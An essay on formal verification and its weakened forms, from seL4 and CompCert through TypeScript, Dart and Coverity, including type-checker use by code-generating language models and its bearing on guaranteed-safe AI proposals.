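# Formal methods that spread by weakening their guarantees, and what they suggest about guaranteed-safe AI

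## Proving programs correct, and the 1996 case for proving less

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a computer program must do and checking whether it does. Their most ambitious use is the full proof of correctness, which covers every input the program could receive. Researchers have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, but very few programs have one. Methods that guarantee less have spread much further: type systems, the memory-safety checks of the programming language Rust, and bug finders such as Facebook's Infer run every day on ordinary software. This history bears on guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These proposals use a world model (a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system or its output against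 that specification. Would guaranteed-safe AI also spread only in a weakened form, and how much safety would that form keep?

### A proof about one array access

Take an array `a` with ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and a function in the language C that returns whichever cell the caller asks for:

```c
int get(int i) {
    return a[i];
}
```

If a caller passes 10, C does not prevent the access. The program reads whatever is in memory after the array, which may be somebody's password. This program lacks memory safety, which means never reading or writing memory that a program isn't allowed to use. Adding one line before the access fixes this: `if (i < 0 || i > 9) return -1;`.

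A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. For this function, a suitable specification is that it never accesses `a` outside cells 0 to 9, whatever the value of `i`. We can prove that the repaired function meets this specification by considering two cases. If `i` is below 0 or above 9, the function returns at the new line and never reaches the array. Otherwise, `i` is between 0 and 9, so the function accesses a cell that exists. These cases cover every possible `i`, so we know the property holds for all 4,294,967,296 values of a 32-bit integer without trying any of them, whereas a test run checks only one.

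The same proof would work for a function that ignores `i` and always returns `a[0]`, because the specification does not require the function to return the right cell. The proof also assumes that the array has ten cells, that the compiler translates C faithfully and that the processor works. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything the guarantee depends on but does not establish. Here it includes the specification as well as the compiler and the processor.

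Writing such arguments by hand is slow, so a tool that does it would be useful. Two properties describe how reliable its results are. A sound analysis never declares a program free of a class of error when the error can occur. A complete analysis never flags a program that is free of the error. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool that flags every program is sound and one that flags none is complete. A more sensible tool might accept an array access only if it finds an explicit comparison in front of it. It would pass the repaired function but flag `a[k % 10]` for an unsigned `k`, even though the remainder is always between 0 and 9. This is a false alarm, a report of an error that cannot occur when the program runs. Another tool might report an access only after finding a concrete input that breaks it. This tool raises no false alarms, but it has missed errors, which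 are real errors of the kind it looks for that it does not report.

Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out that researchers call a static analysis (one that examines a program without running it) sound if it catches all bugs, but a dynamic analysis (one that watches the program run) sound if every bug it reports is real. For proofs and type systems, "sound" has the first meaning. Smaragdakis also warned that analyses that are sound in that sense for a simplified model of a language are typically unsound for the language people actually use.

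Better engineering cannot remove both kinds of mistake. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. In the array example, a checker for out-of-bounds access that was sound, complete and certain to finish could be used to decide whether any program P stops on any input x. One could build a new program that first simulates P on x, without touching `a`, and then reads `a[10]`. The new program would break the specification exactly when P stops on x, so checking it would determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

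A tool builder must then give up soundness, completeness or the certainty of an answer, accept only programs of a restricted form, or ask the programmer for help. Full proof takes the last option. A person supplies the argument and the machine checks each step. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the checking can always finish, but people have to do the work of constructing the argument.

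### What full proof costs and what it buys

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine all the software above it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its abstract specification allows. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no malicious request can subvert it.

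*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports the effort and cost of verifying the seL4 kernel. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. By 2014 the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. The kernel cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry estimate of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification with weaker requirements. (The 2009 paper misprinted the industry figure as $10,000.) It was still expensive compared with ordinary development, since a standard estimating tool predicted that building such a kernel conventionally, with no assurance, would take four person-years.

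Every change to the code requires more proof work. One new system call took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change touched under 5% of the code but disrupted many invariants (facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation), and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. For software that changes daily, this recurring work is arguably a bigger deterrent than the initial proof.

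Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most of these were typos, misreadings of the specification and similar mistakes, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. An earlier stage of the proof, on the design, had already required about 500 changes to the specifications, about half of them because of bugs.

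In 2009, the trusted base of the seL4 proof still included the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, cache management and the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The team later removed the compiler from the base by proving that the compiled binary matches the C code, but the specification still had to be trusted. Klein and colleagues agreed in 2009 with a cynic's possible objection that such a proof only shows that the code has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They replied that the specification is a third of the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so it is free of whole classes of bugs.

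A compiler turned out to be easier to prove correct than a microkernel. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert and proved it correct at the French institute INRIA. The 42,000 lines of code and proof took three person-years, according to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) in *The HACMS program*. They suggest two reasons why the compiler was easier. Its correctness can be stated in a sentence (the output must behave as the source program does), while nobody can say concisely what a correct microkernel is. A compiler is also a chain of separate passes, which Leroy could prove correct one at a time.

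Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) then tested CompCert alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs, ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert at first, silently mistranslated some valid program. Six of CompCert's errors were in the front end, which Leroy had not verified. Two more came from his formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about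 six CPU-years of testing.

In a less well-known follow-up, John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million random programs through newer versions of CompCert and its unverified competitors GCC and Clang, and found no bugs in any of them. Years of testing and fixing had closed most of the visible gap between the verified and unverified compilers. The proof still covers more than the test, since Csmith in its 2011 form generated no strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions. But a user who only wants a compiler that works on typical code might reasonably decide that they don't need the extra assurance.

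### Attackers, and the edges of a proof

The US defence research agency DARPA tested formal methods against deliberate attackers rather than random programs. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, and a "red team" of professional penetration testers tried to break in. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Fisher and colleagues report that at the start, given six weeks and all the source code, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight.

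Sixteen months later the researchers handed over a new quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They had proved that the code is memory safe, drops any malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team again had six weeks and the source code, but could not get in.

The next phase added the helicopter and made the conditions harsher. The researchers used seL4 to divide an onboard computer into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for an ordinary, unverified Linux system with a camera application. They included the Linux system because real vehicles always carry some old software that nobody will rewrite. The red team had administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. It failed to escape the partition or disturb the flight of either vehicle. In one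 test it attacked from inside the quadcopter in mid-air and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

The programme assumed correct hardware and excluded physical attacks, and six weeks without a break-in do not quantify the remaining risk. The result is still strong evidence, because the attackers were skilled and knew everything about the design. But it is evidence for something short of full correctness, since none of the three properties proved of the quadcopter implies that it flies well. The most demanding proof covered a small kernel, whose partitions allowed the Linux system to remain unproved. In the last phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides the rest of the software to keep the vehicle within a permitted area, whatever has gone wrong elsewhere. The political result was modest. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits HACMS with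 a clause in a US defence act that directs the Department of Defense to study such methods.

CompCert's errors had all come from outside the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They spent more than eight months studying three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which are designed to keep data consistent across several machines despite crashes and lost messages, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin and mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They also searched deliberately for bugs in the protocols themselves, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none in this part of the systems, which the proofs covered.

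The bugs were mundane. Verdi's shim layer assumed that one read from the network delivers a whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. The shim also deleted the old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the prover's output too early, and if the prover crashed, the tool reported success for any program. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known of the omission and did not regard it as a bug. Whether it was a bug depends on what users of such a library expect, which a proof cannot determine.

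For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including the widely used Cassandra and ZooKeeper, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total counts, because the verified systems were research prototypes with few features. Comparing only protocol bugs is more reliable, and proof appears to have removed errors from the part it covered. The remaining bugs were in the components around that part, which were typically a few hundred lines long. Code of that size can be tested thoroughly, and the group's toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The seL4 project also keeps test suites alongside its proofs, partly to test code that the proofs assume is correct.

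So full proof worked, within its limits, where people tried it, but they tried it in few places. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. In their ranking of the available techniques, stronger guarantees take more effort. Type systems scale to programs of any size but give the weakest guarantees. Hand-guided proof gives the strongest, but in 2017 it was limited to around 100,000 lines of code.

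### Jackson and Wing's argument for partiality

None of these systems existed in 1996, when Jackson and Wing, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Lightweight formal methods* that most projects should not attempt full proof. Decades of experience, they wrote, had shown that a proof usually costs ten times as much as the specification it is about, and that the specification alone often costs more than a project can afford. (The seL4 figures fit loosely. The team spent seven person-months on specifications and eleven person-years on the kernel's own proof, a ratio of about nineteen, but only about four if one adds the prototype from which it generated one of the specifications.) They therefore expected industry to ignore formal methods until the methods brought immediate benefits. Outside safety-critical work, they thought the realistic benefit was catching serious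 mistakes in specification and design while they are still cheap to fix. That would require much cheaper specifications and automatic analysis, which they proposed to achieve by making formal methods partial in four respects.

Jackson and Wing wanted specification languages small enough for a tool to analyse. Designers of these languages had prized expressive power, and some users treated the notation Z as a form of general mathematics. Jackson later followed this advice with Alloy, which *A Micromodularity Mechanism (2001)* presents as an unusually small and simple language with fully automatic analysis.

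Partiality in modelling means describing only the aspects of a system that are worth the effort. On this view, nobody should begin a specification without knowing which risks it should reduce and where it will be inadequate.

Partial analysis is a response to undecidability. If no tool can be both sound and complete for an expressive language, the tool's designer has to choose which property to give up. Because most specifications contain errors, Jackson and Wing would rather give up the ability to find proofs than the ability to detect errors reliably.

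They left the last respect, composition, as an open problem. A large system needs many partial descriptions, and somebody has to check that these agree. They admitted that nobody understood well how to combine them.

Jackson and Wing expected the objection that partial analysis is just testing under another name, because a program can still contain errors when the tool finds none. If the programmer of `get` had guarded only against negative numbers, a tool that tried every `i` from −8 to 7 would miss the faulty access at 10. They accepted this, but replied that the main trouble with testing is that it so often fails to reveal the bugs that are present. Tests sample a minute fraction of the possible cases. A model checker, a tool that works through all the states of a system description, may cover an enormous number of them and finds bugs far more reliably. In the example, widening the range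 to run from −16 to 15 would expose the error.

This is a good answer if errors are triggered only by accident, since each one fixed lowers the chance of trouble. It is weaker against opponents like the HACMS red team, who read the source code and need only one error that the tool missed. Jackson and Wing were writing about everyday software development and made an exception for safety-critical work.

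A tool builder who accepts their bargain can weaken a guarantee in at least five ways, and many tools combine several:

1. A narrower property: prove that the program stays inside the array, and leave open whether it returns the right cell.
2. Escape hatches: let the programmer switch off or bypass a check at a chosen place in the code.
3. Errors missed by design: give up soundness in exchange for fewer false alarms or a faster answer.
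4. Bounded search: examine every case up to a fixed size and none beyond it.
5. Checks at run time instead of beforehand: let the program start, and stop it just before the bad access.

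## Type systems, from sound proofs to deliberate gaps (1978–2026)

A type is a label, such as `number` or `string` (a piece of text), that determines which operations make sense on a value. Division, for example, makes sense on numbers but not on strings. A type checker is a formal method, though many people who use one every day don't think of it that way. It examines a program before it runs and tries to prove that no operation will receive a value of the wrong type. This property is much narrower than correctness, but a machine can usually prove it in seconds. The only specification the checker needs is the types that programmers write next to their variables and functions.

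### The proof behind a type check

Take a toy language with whole numbers, `true` and `false`, addition, comparison and if-expressions. Two of its typing rules look like this:

```
a : number    b : number        c : boolean    a : T    b : T
------------------------        -----------------------------
     a + b : number                if c then a else b : T
```

`a : number` means "a has type number". If everything above a line holds, so does the statement below it. `T` stands for any one type, so both branches of an if-expression must have the same type. The rule for `a < b` has the same premises as the rule for addition but gives a `boolean`, the type of `true` and `false`.

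We can now check `if 2 < 3 then 4 + 1 else 0`. Since 2 and 3 are numbers, `2 < 3` is a boolean. Since 4 and 1 are numbers, `4 + 1` is a number, and so is 0. The condition is a boolean and both branches are numbers, so the whole expression has type `number`. These steps form a proof, which the checker builds by visiting each part of the expression once, without running anything. No rule applies to `4 + true`, so the checker rejects it.

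Why should anyone trust the rules? When the expression above runs, it changes one step at a time: first to `if true then 4 + 1 else 0`, then to `4 + 1`, then to `5`. An expression is stuck if it is not a finished value and has no next step, like `4 + true`. In 1978 the British computer scientist Robin Milner proved, for the core of the language ML, that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong" in this way. The proof that textbooks now use goes back to Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen (1994) and has two parts:

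- **Progress:** a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step.
- **Preservation:** if an expression of type `T` takes a step, the result also has type `T`.

Progress and preservation together imply soundness. A well-typed expression that isn't finished can take a step, and the result is also well typed, so the same argument applies to it. Execution therefore never reaches a stuck expression, though it may still produce an answer the programmer didn't want. The proof of each property goes through the language rule by rule. For an if-expression with a finished condition, progress holds because a finished boolean can only be `true` or `false`, and the language has a step for each. Preservation holds because that step leaves one of the two branches, and both have type `T`.

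Researchers prove this theorem once for a language, and it then covers every program the checker accepts. This requires much less proof work per program than seL4, where the proof covers a single program and people have to repair it when the program changes.

A sound type checker also rejects some harmless programs. `1 + (if 2 < 3 then 4 else false)` always evaluates to 5, but the checker rejects it because the two branches of the `if` have different types. A smarter checker could evaluate this particular condition in advance. In a full language, though, a condition can depend on any computation, and by Rice's theorem no checker can always predict the result. A sound checker will therefore reject some working code, and language designers have to decide how much of this programmers will tolerate.

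### Java's arrays and TypeScript's gaps

The designers of Java met this problem in the 1990s with arrays. In Java, every string is also an `Object`, the general type that covers all objects. Is an array of strings then also an array of objects? For reading it is, since whatever comes out will be an object. For writing it is not:

```java
String[] names = new String[1];
Object[] things = names;
things[0] = Integer.valueOf(7);
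```

Both variables refer to the same array, so the last line would put a number among the strings. Java's type checker accepts all three lines. But the array records its element type, and at run time Java checks each object against that type before storing it. The last line therefore fails with an `ArrayStoreException`.

This treatment of arrays is called covariance. It was useful because the first version of Java had no way to write a method for "an array of `T`, whatever `T` is". Without covariance, a method for sorting arrays of objects would not have accepted an array of strings, although this is safe because sorting only moves elements around within the same array. Java gained generic types in 2004, and its designers made them stricter than arrays, so a `List<String>` is not a `List<Object>`. They left arrays alone because existing programs relied on the old behaviour. Java's arrays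 are compatible with a slightly weaker soundness theorem, in which a well-typed program may also stop with one of a known set of exceptions. Covariance requires some extra work when storing objects in an array, and an error may first appear when a user is running the program.

TypeScript, which Microsoft released in 2012, goes further. It adds types to JavaScript, the language of web pages. According to GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025), its creator Anders Hejlsberg wanted to help teams whose JavaScript programs had grown too large to reason about. The TypeScript compiler checks the types, deletes them and outputs ordinary JavaScript. Here is the array problem again:

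```ts
const names: string[] = ["Ada"];
const things: (string | number)[] = names;
things.push(7);
for (const n of names) console.log(n.toUpperCase());
```

The type `string | number` means "a string or a number". TypeScript accepts this program even with its `strict` option on. The program prints `ADA` and then crashes, because the number 7 has no `toUpperCase` method. Java would have stopped the program at the faulty write. TypeScript's types no longer exist when the program runs, so the 7 gets into the array and the crash comes later, at a line that looks fine. If the last line had printed `n + "!"` instead, the output would have included `7!`, with no error.

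The TypeScript team left this gap deliberately. Its design goals list a sound or "provably correct" type system as a non-goal and aim instead for a balance between correctness and productivity. The team also had little choice, because two other goals require that types be fully erasable and that TypeScript preserve the run-time behaviour of all JavaScript code. These goals rule out Java's solution, which needs types at run time. TypeScript could then be sound only by rejecting covariant arrays, along with a good deal of existing JavaScript that uses them safely. *Soundness*, a page of the official TypeScript documentation, gives much the same reason, that a type system for a language already decades old has to trade soundness against simplicity and usability.

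TypeScript also has an escape hatch, the type `any`. The compiler doesn't check what a program does with an `any` value, and lets the value pass into a variable of almost any other type:

```ts
const reply = JSON.parse('{"age": "41"}');
const age: number = reply.age;
console.log(age + 1);
```

In TypeScript, `JSON.parse` turns text, often from another computer, into a value of type `any`, so the compiler accepts a program's claim that `age` is a number even if it is the string `"41"`. If the program then prints `age + 1`, JavaScript joins the two and prints `411`. For most of TypeScript's history, the compiler also fell back on `any` by default when it could not work out a type, so programmers did not always know they were using it. Since version 6.0, released in 2026, the default settings turn many of these silent cases into errors. `any` is useful because it lets a team add types to an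 old program one file at a time and leave the rest as it is.

Facebook built a competitor called Flow, which, unlike TypeScript, aimed at soundness, but it lost. The blog post *JavaScript and Sound Types* (2024) describes TypeScript as the only real option by then for a JavaScript developer who wanted static types, and attributes its dominance to the fact that most published JavaScript packages support it. That support would attract users whatever the checker guaranteed, so TypeScript's success doesn't show that developers preferred an unsound checker.

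### What it costs to make mixed programs sound

A language that combines typed and untyped code can depart from TypeScript's approach by keeping the types at run time and checking every value that passes from untyped code into typed code. Researchers often reserve "gradual typing" for this sound version and call TypeScript's version "optional typing".

For a simple value such as a character, one quick test at the boundary is enough. A function is harder, because no test at the boundary can establish what it will return on later calls. The language has to wrap the function and check each call. In *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues (2016) measured how much these checks slow programs down in Typed Racket, a mature language of this kind in which each module is either typed or untyped. They prepared typed and untyped versions of every module in twelve programs. A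 program with *n* modules then has 2ⁿ possible mixtures, and they timed every one, because a team that adds types gradually could end up with any of them.

One of the programs, `suffixtree`, finds the longest text that two strings share. It has six modules and so 64 mixtures. Fully typed, it took 0.7 times as long as the untyped original, because the compiler could use the types to produce faster code. But partly typed versions were up to 105 times slower than the original, and only 6 of the 64 mixtures stayed within a factor of three. Adding types to the module `label` first would make the program 88 times slower. Typing a second module could bring that to 104, and with five modules typed the program would still be about 103 times slower, improving only after the last one was converted.

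Three of the twelve programs slowed down by at most a factor of three in every mixture of typed and untyped modules, but only 1% of the mixtures of a ten-module audio synthesizer stayed within that limit. Takikawa and colleagues concluded that the slowdown from enforcing soundness in Typed Racket was not tolerable.

Two replies followed in 2017. In *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead*, Bolz-Tereick, Siek and Tobin-Hochstadt ran the same benchmarks with an experimental compiler that optimises a program while it runs, and found that this can greatly reduce the overhead. A talk at SPLASH (2017), a programming-languages conference, presented a language that gives up a little flexibility so that its checks run quickly, and reported minimal overhead even on benchmarks that were hard for earlier systems. The slowdowns are therefore not inevitable, but both remedies require control over the language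 or the system that runs it. TypeScript's designers have neither, because its output must behave exactly like JavaScript and run in browsers that other companies make.

### How Dart became stricter

Google's language Dart went against most of this history by strengthening its guarantees. Its types were optional and unsound when it appeared in 2011. The checker only gave warnings, and in normal use a program ran as though the types were not there. Dart 2, released in August 2018, made a sound type system mandatory. Where the checker cannot verify a type in advance, the compiler inserts a run-time check. The Dart equivalent of the array example still compiles, but it stops at the line that adds the number, as in Java.

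At that point any variable could still hold `null`, which represents a missing value, and a program that tried to use `null` as a string would fail. Dart 2.12 introduced null safety in March 2021. A variable of type `String` now always contains a string, while one that may also hold `null` has type `String?`. The checker rejects code that uses a `String?` as a string without first testing it for `null`.

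Google phased this change in over two years. Each package could opt in separately, and a migration tool suggested the new annotations. Google advised package authors to wait until the packages they depended on had moved. Programs that mixed migrated and unmigrated packages still ran, but without the full guarantee. Dart 3 ended this mixed mode in May 2023, when nearly all of the most popular packages supported null safety.

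This was possible partly because Google controlled the language and its compilers, so it could add run-time checks and eventually withdraw the old behaviour. The more disruptive change also came in 2018, when Dart had relatively few users. Flutter, the app-building framework that made the language popular, only reached version 1.0 that December. Programmers benefited too, because a compiler that can rely on the types produces smaller and faster programs. Still, people probably came to Dart for Flutter rather than for soundness. *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) credited Flutter when the language entered the top 20 of the TIOBE popularity index for the first time that month.

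Dart still lets programmers bypass some static checks. The type `dynamic` postpones checks until the program runs, and an exclamation mark after a variable asserts that it is not `null`. Unlike TypeScript, Dart tests these assertions at run time, so a wrong one stops the program instead of letting a bad value through.

### How many bugs types catch

*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) provides the best direct measurement for JavaScript. The researchers randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from public GitHub projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added types around the faulty lines and ran both Flow and TypeScript. The added types had to be consistent with the corrected program, since otherwise a suitably wrong annotation could "detect" any bug. In their example, a function meant to add two numbers receives `3` and `"0"` and returns `"30"`. Once both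 inputs have the type `number`, both checkers report the mistake.

TypeScript caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. This probably underestimates what types prevent, because the sample contained only bugs that had reached a public repository, often after testing and review. Developers using a type checker would fix many others within minutes of making them. On the other hand, Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was and assumed a team that annotates its whole program and acts on every error. Most of the bugs that escaped both checkers were failures to implement what the software was supposed to do, which types of this kind cannot express.

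Flow also caught 60, and 57 of them were the same bugs, so being designed to come closer to soundness gave Flow no visible advantage on this sample. The choice of which property to check mattered much more. TypeScript 2.0 had just introduced an option for strict checking of `null`, which let it catch 22 bugs that the previous version could not and raised its total from 38 to 60, an increase of 58%.

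Comparing whole languages has been less informative. In 2014, Ray, Posnett and colleagues examined 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages and counted the changes whose descriptions suggested a bug fix. After adjusting for factors such as project size and age, they reported that 11 languages had a statistically significant association with defects, and that strong and static typing were associated with modestly fewer defects. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and could confirm only 4 of the 11 associations, all of them tiny in practice. They found that many of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes, and that the original study had counted translation files as TypeScript because they have the same `.ts` ending. The original team published a rebuttal, but the effect was small even by their account. Projects in different languages also differ in purpose and programmers,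 so I would not expect any count like this to isolate the effect of types.

### Type checkers and AI-written code

In August 2025 TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub, ahead of Python and JavaScript, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. It had gained more than a million contributors in a year, a rise of 66%, while JavaScript grew by 25%. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) attributes part of TypeScript's growth to popular web frameworks that now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. Luau, a gradually typed language for the games platform Roblox, grew by 194% in a year, according to InfoQ (2026).

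GitHub's other explanation is that types help catch AI models' mistakes. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents drafted more than 40% of the changes proposed on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. To support its explanation, GitHub cites a finding by Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by open-weight models were type errors. GitHub invites readers to imagine 94% of their failures disappearing, but the figure covers only programs that fail to compile, and most faulty programs do compile. In later tests by Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, 98.1% of the short programs written by Qwen-2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from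 2024, compiled, but only 82.3% did what the task required. Compilation errors could explain at most about 11% of that model's failures.

Mündler and colleagues used types to prevent errors while a language model is still writing a program. Each time the model proposes a token (a short piece of text), a checker tests whether the unfinished program could still grow into a well-typed one. If not, the model has to pick a different token. Ordinary type checkers work only on complete programs, so the researchers built a new one for a subset of TypeScript. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num` and was about to add `, 10)`. The function `parseInt` needs a string and `num` was a number, so the checker blocked that continuation. The model instead wrote `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string, and finished the program correctly.

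The method cut compilation errors by more than half. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote new code or translated it from another language, and by 37% when they repaired code that did not compile.

Biagiola and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same six models, generating about 100,000 programs, but in nearly every configuration the models produced more correct programs without the checker. For Qwen-2.5 at the lowest randomness setting, the success rate on one benchmark was 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it. They attribute the loss to the checker's incompleteness. It does not support several ordinary features of TypeScript, including a function that calls another function defined further down the file. When a model starts to write such a valid call, the checker blocks it and pushes the model towards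 code it would rarely write. Sometimes the model then keeps generating text until it runs out of time.

To test this explanation, they varied how much of a language a simpler, syntax-only checker accepted. With a complete checker, constrained models outperformed unconstrained ones, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. With incomplete checkers, performance fell by as much as 97%. A human programmer who hits a false alarm can read the error message, rewrite the line or resort to `any`, but a model constrained this way gets no error message and has to choose a different token from the one it preferred.

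Coding agents more often use the type checker the way people do, by running it on finished code and responding to the errors. *Opera* (2026), which proposes a second model as a critic for coding agents, describes an agent that received two type errors, fixed one and then searched other files while the compiler continued to report the other. After the critic pointed to the remaining error, the agent corrected it with a one-line change. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who is more sceptical that types help AI, wrote in August 2025 that the elaborate types in some TypeScript libraries confused models, which responded to the resulting errors with changes that did not help. Python was worse in his experience, because its type checkers disagree about the rules.

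Agents can also add types to old programs that have none. *AgenticTyper* (2026) uses agents to annotate JavaScript projects until the TypeScript compiler reports no errors. After each edit, it strips out the types and compares the resulting JavaScript with the original to detect any change in behaviour, even if the project has no tests. This works only because TypeScript's types are erasable, a design goal that also stands in the way of soundness. When an error can't be fixed without changing the program's behaviour, the agents insert a comment that tells the compiler to ignore it, and they flag it for human review if it looks like a real bug.

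## Bug finders that stopped promising to find every bug (2000–2026)

An ordinary type checker treats 9 and 10 alike, as numbers, so it cannot tell whether `a[i]` stays inside an array of ten cells. Static analyzers often can, and they don't require anyone to add types to the program first. In the early 2000s, a group in Paris built a sound analyzer for C by excluding most C programs, while a group in California gave up soundness so that its analyzer could handle nearly any C program.

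### How an analyzer covers every run at once

The sound approach uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The analyzer doesn't run a program on particular values. It works through the code with descriptions that cover many values at once, such as "between 0 and 9". Take a loop over the ten-cell array `a`:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    int j = 9 - i;
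    a[i] = 0;
    a[i + j] = 1;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyzer keeps a range for each variable. Before the loop, the range of `i` is [0, 0]. After one pass `i` may also be 1, so the range at the top of the loop grows to [0, 1], and after another pass to [0, 2]. Some loops run a billion times, so after a few passes the analyzer stops extending the range one step at a time and widens it to everything from 0 to the largest possible integer. Inside the loop, the test `i < 10` cuts this back to [0, 9]. One more pass turns [0, 9] into [1, 10], which the wide range at the top already includes. The ranges no longer change, so the analysis can stop, and it has proved that `a[i]` is always a valid access.

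The second access is valid too, because `i + j` is always 9. But the analyzer records only that `i` and `j` each lie in [0, 9], not how they are related, so it computes a range of [0, 18] for their sum. It raises a false alarm because 10 to 18 lie outside the array.

A range in this analysis includes every value the variable can take, which makes the analysis sound, but it may also include values the variable can't take, which causes the false alarms. The tool's designers could remove this false alarm by also tracking sums and differences of pairs of variables, which would preserve the fact that `i + j` is 9. That takes more time and memory, and another program may depend on a relationship that the tool still doesn't track.

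### Astrée and Coverity

Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris began work on the analyzer Astrée in 2001. It looks for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and accesses outside an array. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contains no such errors. The analysis was fully automatic and took 80 minutes on a PC.

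Astrée achieved this by accepting only a narrow class of programs, those that use no recursion and never request more memory while running. Engineers had drawn the control logic as diagrams and generated much of the code from them, so the same few patterns recurred throughout. One was the digital filter, a calculation that smooths sensor readings. Plain ranges cannot bound the output of some filters, so the group designed a special description for them, and kept adding others until the false alarms were gone. One improvement removed alarms all over the program and in similar programs, so the effort achieved much more than it would have on a web browser.

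Coverity started as a research tool at Stanford and went on sale in 2002. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block, Chelf and colleagues (2010) explain why they never aimed for soundness. They wanted to check millions of lines of code with little setup and to report as many serious errors as possible with few false alarms. Giving up soundness let them start with the easy cases and ignore any construct that caused too many false alarms or took too long to analyse. The tool skipped whole files if necessary.

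It also let them cope with code that is not quite C. Every compiler accepts its own variant of the language, and programmers treat whatever their compiler accepts as correct. One networking company's code had a function with two parameters of the same name, which the C standard forbids. An unsound tool can skip an isolated oddity, whereas a sound one would have to stop or assume the worst possible behavior. By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed Coverity, for more than a billion lines of code in total.

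Those customers had little patience with false alarms. In Bessey and colleagues' experience, trouble easily starts when more than 30% of reports are false. People begin to ignore the tool and dismiss complicated but genuine errors as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and it typically chose to miss some bugs rather than raise more false alarms. Users also rejected correct reports. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets you write one cell past the end of an array. The company dropped some checks because their reports were too hard to explain. For many years these included checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other.

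Missed errors attracted far less attention. A mistake in the early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Finding more errors could even annoy customers. One company had fixed about half of its 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the total to 3,600, and the manager was furious. Such a vendor has a much stronger commercial reason to reduce false alarms than missed errors, unless a customer asks why the tool didn't find a bug they already knew about.

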